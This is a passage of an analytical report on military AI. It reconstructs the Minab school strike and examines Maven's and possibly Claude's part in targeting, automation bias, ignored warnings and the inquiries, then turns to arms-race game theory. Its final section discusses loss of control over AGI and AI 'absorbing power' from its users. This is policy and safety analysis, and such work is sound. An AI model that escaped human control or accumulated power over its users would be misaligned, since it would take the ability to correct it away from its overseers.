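However, most of this work doesn't have to happen on the day of the strike. Airfields and headquarters don't move, so three people working ordinary hours could spend an hour on each of 1,000 such sites in about two months. Someone should still check each site again shortly before the strike, because buildings change their use. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers would normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Spending another hour on each of the 1,000 sites within 48 hours would take about 21 reviewers at a time, working around the clock.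 Reviewers have much less time to check a missile launcher that software found ten minutes ago and that may soon drive away.

Commanders also decide how many targets the reviewers face. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do, but that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics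 warn*.

### Why more time may not help

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten civilian buildings, all listed because of outdated database entries. A reviewer who checks each target against the same database will catch none of the ten, even with a whole day for each. A reviewer who compares each site with a new satellite image might catch eight. If a colleague then checks the list against a third source, such as local business listings, and also catches 80% of the remaining mistakes, the expected number left falls from two to 0.4. But if the colleague only reads the first reviewer's notes, both mistakes remain.

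Automation bias makes this worse. If the reviewer with the satellite images has come to trust the list and looks properly at only half of it, she will catch about four of the ten mistakes. She could easily get into this habit, because someone who approves all 1,000 targets will be right 99% of the time. She may also get little feedback on her mistakes, because news of a wrongly bombed building in enemy territory can take a long time to reach her.

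### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, videos and satellite images. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and the teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and drove to the supermarket. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The strikes hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

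A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base. It concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an activist outlet's account that quotes the mission at length. After the first hit the lower floor, children moved upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, published months earlier, describes three strikes and says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first explosion or whether the later missiles were already programmed to follow.

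Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, March 3 | No total | At least 110 |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Amnesty International | 168 | No figure |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | At least 175 | No figure |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |
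| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |

Some of the official figures are inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes the judiciary's breakdown of its 110 children as 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats CNN's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The 168 is probably the total toll rather than the number of children, since AP says state media gave 168 as the toll for everyone. Airwars is the most reliable source because it spent months identifying victims by name. It named 157 people, including 26 members of the school's staff and five parents who each lost at least one child.

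### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had been a school for about ten years. Just Security reports that satellite images show it gained a fence and three public entrances and lost its watchtowers between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

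The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with intelligence on foreign forces, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command used that classification to create the coordinates for the strike, reportedly without checking it against current images or intelligence. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). This may be why nobody had corrected the classification.

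One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reported this in an investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An American official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it.

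The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff to type in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years late. Outdated data was already a known problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the entrances and play area were already visible, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years without updating its entry. A reviewer who expected a naval base and had no older picture for comparison could easily have missed the signs of a school.

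Target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, might have caught this mistake, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets before operations against Iran, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for this target. A lawyer's review would probably not have helped. As Just Security points out, a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would have had the same wrong information as everyone else.

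### The ignored warnings

Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that the military ignored these warnings for "expediency". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the sources attributed the decision to ignore them to senior commanders and said it led directly to the strike on the school.

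If this is right, the software displayed warnings and people disregarded them, so automation bias does not fully explain the mistake. Accepting a recommendation and dismissing a warning both save time, so a commander in a hurry has reason to do both.

It is unclear whether the warnings were specific to this building or appeared on many old entries. If half of 1,000 targets had carried the same alert, reviewing each flagged target for an hour would have taken 500 hours, and a commander who wanted to attack the next morning would have needed far more reviewers or a shorter list.

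### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon began building another check on its strikes. It adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned about 200 people to the work. Around 30 of them worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and others joined the regional commands. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of this effort was gone by the start of the Iran war. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

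Ten people could not have reviewed every target on the first day. If each worked for 12 hours, they would have had about seven minutes per target, and a single adviser would have had 43 seconds. The advisers' most useful work would have come earlier. Former staff told ProPublica that the team would have started months ahead, by mapping where Iranian civilians lived and worked and by updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not attack. Checking the target database against that list can reveal mistakes, because even software could flag a building recorded as a school in one and as part of a naval base in the other.

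Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm and lost his job in 2025, says the cuts also stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He says the list was already well known to be out of date when he worked there. This weakens the case that the cuts caused the deaths. The analyst wrote the note in 2019, years before the centre existed, and the building's entry remained wrong while the centre was fully staffed. Nobody has shown publicly that the staff would have checked this school before the war. But they were among the few people whose job was to look for such buildings, and Bloomberg later reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

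The programme also had opponents in the military policy debate, who argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could discourage commanders from acting quickly. Minab is evidence against at least the first claim, because the existing procedures included several chances to find the school and all of them were missed.

### Blaming people or blaming the software

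In March 2026, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. The IRGC compound was a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list that Central Command has built over decades. The American military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so it had little reason to use image recognition on a site it thought it knew. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

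Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because a program can compare far more pictures and documents than an analyst can. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to examine. This is plausible for a school that was on public maps, but such a check would help less with a clinic that opened last month, or in a country with poor maps.

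Bloomberg's later investigation put more of the blame on how people used Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility and that Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. They said some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

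These accounts are compatible. An old label can look more trustworthy as a software recommendation than it did in the database. Just Security warns that Maven may have "laundered" the mistake in this way, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the important danger is that AI amplifies existing failures, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. An officer might see the school's site ranked 40th of 1,000 naval and missile targets. That ranking would reflect how much the site would matter if the label were right, and reading it as evidence that the label is right would be a serious mistake.

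The accounts disagree about what would have happened without Maven. If the site had been on Central Command's list for decades, planners with older tools might well have attacked it on the first day anyway. Someone might have noticed the school if planning had taken the extra hours that Maven saved, but slower reviews had missed it for years.

Reports also differ on how the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither statement shows that Claude had anything to do with this building. American officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and Just Security says officials thought it unlikely.

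| Claim about AI's part in the strike | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Pentagon officials | Established |
| The data available to Maven labelled the school as military | Preliminary US inquiry and several news organisations | Well supported |
| Maven recommended attacking the site | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported but not officially confirmed |
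| Staff trusted Maven too much | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Reported, and hard to prove for a single decision |
| Claude helped select the school | Its general use within Maven | Inferred |
| A slower process would have caught the mistake | Maven's effect on working time | Inferred, with some evidence against it |

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's reporting supports this. But it doesn't show that human approval catches mistakes, because the person who approved the strike apparently believed the target was a naval facility.

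### The inquiries

By late October, the Pentagon had investigated the strike but had not published its findings. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, and the full investigation was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the full investigation. Central Command received the findings in April and then kept examining the causes. An official told CNN that the causes went back years and involved many layers of mistakes.

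DIA analysts also normally study all the available intelligence after a notable strike to work out what happened, but by early July nobody had ordered them to do so. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Others said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation and that the Pentagon wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment like the 2025 one that contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Whatever the reason, commanders still attacking Iran could not see evidence that might have helped them avoid a similar mistake.

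Congress has also had trouble getting answers. Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on October 13 for the investigation's status and a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. By October 23, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not announced a date. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

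The administration has not directly accepted responsibility for Minab either. Trump first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks, and said in the summer that he didn't think the United States had done it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closer when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

On September 17, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base next door but does not mean that anyone knowingly aimed at children. The mission thought the Americans had failed to update their databases and to confirm that the building was a military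 objective. It judged this worse than negligence, saying they had acted "recklessly" while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The mission found no evidence of any military use of the school.

The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. Lawyers may also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that a reckless violation can be one. Just Security, writing before CNN described the ignored warnings, argued that a mistake based on old data falls well short of a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty, and that commanders would be unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification.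 On that argument, their liability could depend heavily on what the targeting platform's alerts said.

### What Central Command changed

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The command has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

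These changes address the right problem, because public maps and recent images can contradict the official database. They can also save time. Suppose Maven flags 300 of 1,000 targets, including nine of the ten that are civilian. Analysts who spent an hour on each flagged target would finish in 300 hours, instead of the 1,000 needed to check every target. But 291 of the 300 flags would be false alarms, and staff under pressure might start dismissing flags, as sailors did with the Navy's maintenance prompts. CNN's account suggests Central Command had this problem before Minab.

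Maven still can't correct the military's official databases by itself, and some defence officials worry that old or wrong intelligence will cause more deaths. There may also be too few people to fix the entries. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

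## Why do governments adopt military AI before it is proven?

The Pentagon ordered a permanent Maven programme without publishing a recent measure of the software's accuracy, and Russia kept using the V2U drone after it had caused civilian casualties. The usual explanation for such haste is fear of a rival. The strength of that explanation depends on what a government would gain by moving first. Governments also have reasons to hurry that have little to do with rivals.

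### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Suppose a country buys software that cuts the time it needs to find and hit a missile launcher from an hour to five minutes. It may want the software only for defence, but its neighbour's launchers are now less likely to survive the start of a war, so the neighbour may buy similar software or plan to fire its missiles sooner.

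Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the security dilemma to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds by arming too, both states may spend a lot of money and end up with the same balance of power as before. War may also become worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much military advantage for either.

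Scharre worries particularly about AI's speed. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were bad. A similar contest for speed in financial markets has produced "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes prices collapse suddenly. Regulators can halt trading when that happens, but no one has comparable authority in a war.

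### Two games

Whether a state should adopt a weapon early depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the tables below, states A and B each choose whether to adopt a system early or wait until they have tested it properly. The numbers are invented scores from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| Game 1 | B waits | B adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

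If B waits, A gets 4 by adopting early and 3 by waiting. If B adopts early, A gets 2 by adopting early and 1 by waiting. Adopting early is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both adopt early and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

| Game 2 | B waits | B adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
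| A adopts early | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here an untested system is risky enough that adopting it alone is worse than waiting together. A should wait if it expects B to wait, and adopt early if it expects B to adopt early, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let q be the probability that B waits. A's average score is 1 + 3q if it waits and 2 + q if it adopts early, so A should wait if q is above 50%. If being the only one to wait scored 0 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 67% sure that B would wait.

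Even in the first game, restraint can last if the states play every year and each would permanently stop waiting once another adopted early. A state that adopts early gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while mutual restraint gives it 3 every year and a higher total from the third year on. But if early adoption stays hidden for three years, the totals don't become equal until the end of the sixth year.

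Governments don't publish their scores, so an outsider has to infer which game they are in. One clue is how much a state gains by adopting alone. Terminal guidance for drones looks like the first game, because it seems to multiply hit rates several times and an army already at war can't wait years for tests. A system that picks its own targets and often picks wrongly may be closer to the second game.

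The best evidence of which game a government is in would be its reaction to proof that its rival was holding back. It would adopt anyway in the first game and slow down in the second. Private planning documents would show this better than speeches, since even a government in the first game benefits from saying it would wait if others did.

Such proof is hard to get because outsiders can learn little from inspecting software. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that states may have no way to find out whose drone-swarming algorithm is better except by fighting. This makes trust difficult, so states may adopt early even when they are in the second game.

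### How racing reduces safety

The two games allow only a choice between waiting and adopting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up. The competitors are teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, but the paper suggests that the model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

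Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

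In this model, disaster is more likely when competition is close. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, d. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own to just below s − d. Winning this way is worth about s − d to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore try to overtake if s is greater than d/e, so the leader lowers its safety level to d/e to stay ahead. If e is 1, the chance of disaster is 60% with a gap of 0.4 and 90% with a gap of 0.1. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the chance is 20%.

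Extra rivals usually increase the risk, partly because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. A second reason applies when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n equally cautious teams then wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety slightly, the cut adds risk only if that team wins, so the expected harm from the cut falls as n grows, but the benefit does not. The equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1.

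The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information increases the risk in the model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Ignorance is always safest, but either of the other two columns can show the higher risk. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. More rivals can also reduce the risk slightly when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks in that case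 and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The result concerns information about capability. Rival armed forces may still have reason to share evidence that they are testing their weapons carefully, because it could persuade a state to wait in the second game.

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out several things, including partial information, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and a race that develops over time. Other omissions matter more for narrow military AI. The model's race has one winner, while armies keep buying new versions and can copy an enemy's drone after shooting it down. A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, while a drone that attacks its own side's lorries mostly harms the army that launched it, which gives that army a reason to test it. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but testing can also make a weapon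 work better. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts for military AI, though a more realistic model would probably still show the effect of a close rival.

### Reasons to hurry that come from inside a government

Officials can measure how quickly they buy something long before they know whether it works in war. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) promises innovation and lethality "at breakneck speed". According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the department also asked for $500 million for "Pace Setting Projects", which are partly meant to demonstrate an "accelerated pace of execution". Congress is pressing for speed too. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* of the "lagging pace" at which the department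 buys innovative technology.

This kind of pressure led the developers of an older aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, to cut back on testing. The Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Its developers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused one of the crashes, which killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Programmes can be rushed even when the bureaucracy is slow. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

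Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre reports that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. A drone with the V-22's fault would have killed nobody on board, so there would have been even less pressure to delay it. Governments also accept an unproven machine more easily because they want to avoid losing soldiers, and public support with them, at least when the people most at risk from its mistakes are foreign civilians.

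Civilian technology has made many of these weapons cheap. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attacked in the Red Sea with guided weapons costing about $20,000 each. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. If a $20,000 drone turns out to be bad, an armed force loses little and can try another, but a bad warship would do serious damage to its budget. Freedberg's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that the Pentagon might give up some "exquisite" weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if Congress didn't provide the extra money it had asked for.

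Suppliers have an interest in early orders. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) found that over two years, leading AI laboratories and their investors had moved from talking about benefits for humanity to describing a contest for global power that required support from national-security agencies. They may have believed it, but it was also good for business. The government's own industrial policy can also encourage early orders. The Pentagon's drone request includes $16.9 billion for "Asset Purchases and Industrial Demand Signal", so orders are partly meant to persuade companies that building factories will be profitable, and they can do this before anyone knows how well the drones work.

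Staff of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group test systems alongside the companies that make them and give those companies live feedback, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This should help engineers fix faults quickly. It may also make the staff reluctant to reject a product they have spent months improving.

An armed force at peace may not learn that a weapon is bad until it fights, whereas a company with a bad product soon hears from its customers. Secrecy makes failures even easier to overlook. Details of the drone plan and of $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" are classified, so the public documents omit them. The Pentagon has good reason to hide from enemies which camouflage defeats its software, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from hearing about failed tests they might have objected to.

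### Is it an arms race?

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race". RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Scharre objects to the phrase "AI arms race" for a different reason. AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile, and militaries were spending little on it in 2021. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals raise military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Military spending normally grows 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and may reach 25%. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In October 2025, Scharre still put the share at roughly 1%.

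That figure now needs updating. The table uses the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Spending | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2020 estimate | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and command networks, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% of $1,450 billion |
| The same without the new computing infrastructure | $12.5 billion | 1.1% of $1,100 billion |
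| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2027 request | $54.0 billion | 3.7% of $1,450 billion |

The comparison is rough because the categories differ. The 2027 figures include drones that people fly by remote control and networks that would exist without AI. Spending is hard to count even for a single year. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the previous year's $13.4 billion for autonomy scattered across 348 budget lines.

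Congress may also never approve most of the increase. The request depends on $350 billion that would require a separate bill, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure and all but about $1 billion of the $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's version of the ordinary defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of the extra request into regular spending. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group.

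Scharre's 1% is therefore out of date as a share of what the Pentagon requests, but it may still be close to what the Pentagon receives. The whole request would raise American defence spending by 44% in a year, far above Wallace's threshold, while a budget of $1.1 trillion would raise it by about 9%, before inflation. Neither figure settles whether Wallace's definition is met, since it also requires at least two countries to raise spending this way because of each other. The American request also covers barracks repairs and missiles as well as AI.

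Scharre prefers to call it a competition in adoption. He told Rodriguez that having a technology first, or having the best version, usually matters less than working out how to use it, as armies once had to do with tanks and aeroplanes. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races between the United States and China. Four are to develop the most advanced AI, to use it in national security, to use it across the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the first race but is in a weaker position in the others, and they blame slow purchasing and a resistant culture for its trouble with military adoption. To improve adoption, they want government and companies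 to work more closely together, but this could make the race to the bottom harder to avoid if it shortens testing.

The think tank CEPA argues that profit drives competition in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. This fairly describes most AI investment but is less reassuring about military use, since the American forces that fought Iran used a commercial language model within Maven.

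The dispute matters because talk of a race may help to cause one. Scharre argued in an article excerpted by CNAS (2019), the think tank where he works, that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. The second game shows how this could happen. If speeches about a race lead A to put the chance that B will wait at 40% instead of 60%, A should switch to adopting early, even though the weapons have not changed. In the first game the speeches make no difference, because A would adopt early anyway.

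It is hard to measure how much talk of a threat from China has influenced military AI adoption. Officials often use it to get a slow bureaucracy moving, and the purchases that follow may have as much to do with suppliers and budget deadlines as with fear of China.

### Reasons for caution

Commanders have strong reasons to want proof. A weapon that fails in the rain or hits the wrong vehicle can lose a battle, so military equipment is often tougher than the civilian version, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents, and armed forces have rarely used the automatic modes of such systems in war. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers commonly say they want a human "in the loop", although official policy doesn't require it. He attributes this to healthy scepticism about systems that sometimes get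 things wrong.

A fast strike can be legal and still be a political mistake. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might split an alliance or turn local people against the troops who rely on them for information. Summers concludes that good oversight is a military advantage, and that before fully integrating AI into targeting, allied governments should agree which judgements to leave to people.

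These incentives don't always determine what governments do. Scharre told TIME that his concern about accidents is a minority view among national-security officials, who tend to prioritize staying ahead of competitors. He thinks battlefield effectiveness will ultimately decide the matter, so officers who prefer human control may have to give it up if an enemy does better without it.

Armed forces can keep strict safety standards during intense rivalry. The US Navy's submarine force has an extremely low accident rate, which Scharre credits to its rigorous procedures, while Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more accidents. But militaries may have less incentive to be as careful with targeting software, because its errors usually kill people on the other side, while a fault in a submarine can drown its own crew.

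## Would good narrow AI make governments want general AI less?

Commanders who want proof that a weapon works have good reason to prefer a targeting program they can test over an AGI that nobody knows how to control. If narrow programs like this also provided most of the military advantage AI can offer, governments might see little reason to build AGI. This argument is fairly strong for a government that considers only its own armed forces, but much weaker for one that fears what a rival might build.

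### The argument and the policy behind it

The argument comes mainly from Tegmark and Aguirre, although both are advising governments rather than predicting what they will do. It needs four premises:

1. Armed forces want to keep control of their technology.
2. Tool AI, much of it narrow, can supply most of the advantage.
3. Nobody yet knows how to control AGI.
4. Governments understand all this and follow their own interests.

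If all four are true, a government should buy tools and leave AGI alone.

Tegmark observes in *The Hopium Wars* that today's military AI is tool AI, because military leaders don't want to lose control of it. This is broadly right about guided drones and image classifiers, but in practice armed forces tolerate a lot of uncertainty. Aguirre thinks current AI is not trustworthy or secure enough for weapons and command systems, yet the American forces that fought Iran used a language model within Maven.

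Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. He adds that engineers can combine limited components into a broad, powerful system that people can still supervise. Maven is a rough military example of such a system. However, his claim that tool AI can provide almost everything people want is based mostly on civilian cases such as medicine, where no enemy is trying to defeat the tool.

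Both men think AGI would be uncontrollable with present methods. Tegmark complains that most work on making language models safe trains them not to say bad things and does little about their goals. In a later paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" from its users instead of giving them more. Tegmark therefore calls the contest a "suicide race", because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also lists loss of control as a danger of racing, and points out that at most one country could win.

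Tegmark's alternative is for governments to allow any AI tool that meets national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. The standards would require companies to quantify their risks. Jet-engine makers have to state a failure rate, currently below 0.0001% per hour, and a company that wanted to build AGI could not do so until it had a similar figure for its own risks. Each country would adopt the standards for its own benefit, and the United States and China could later press other countries to follow.

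Aguirre would also redirect national-security money. He wants an "Apollo project" for AI that people can trust, rather than a "Manhattan project" for AGI. It would pay for security features built into chips, mathematical proofs that an off-switch works, and tools that rewrite existing software in a provably secure form. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, likewise proposed tool AI for defence after a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan project for AGI.

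Aguirre accepts that delaying AGI has drawbacks, such as slower cures for disease, but thinks people can still get most of its benefits once someone has made it safe. This reasoning works only if nobody else builds AGI in the meantime.

### How much AGI would add on the battlefield

Tegmark wrote in 2024 that AGI would not add much to what tool AI will be able to deliver, but he offered no military analysis. The political scientist Alex Weisiger analyzes the military effects in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and expects AGI to bring real but limited gains from better or faster decisions.

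Better decision-making can only help so much, because enemies deliberately act unpredictably. If a general secretly tosses a coin to choose between attacking through a northern or a southern pass, even the most intelligent defender possible will guess wrong half the time. Even a brilliant plan can be a gamble. Germany conquered France in 1940 partly by deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British commanders had noticed the deception sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might find the best plan available, but that plan could still be risky.

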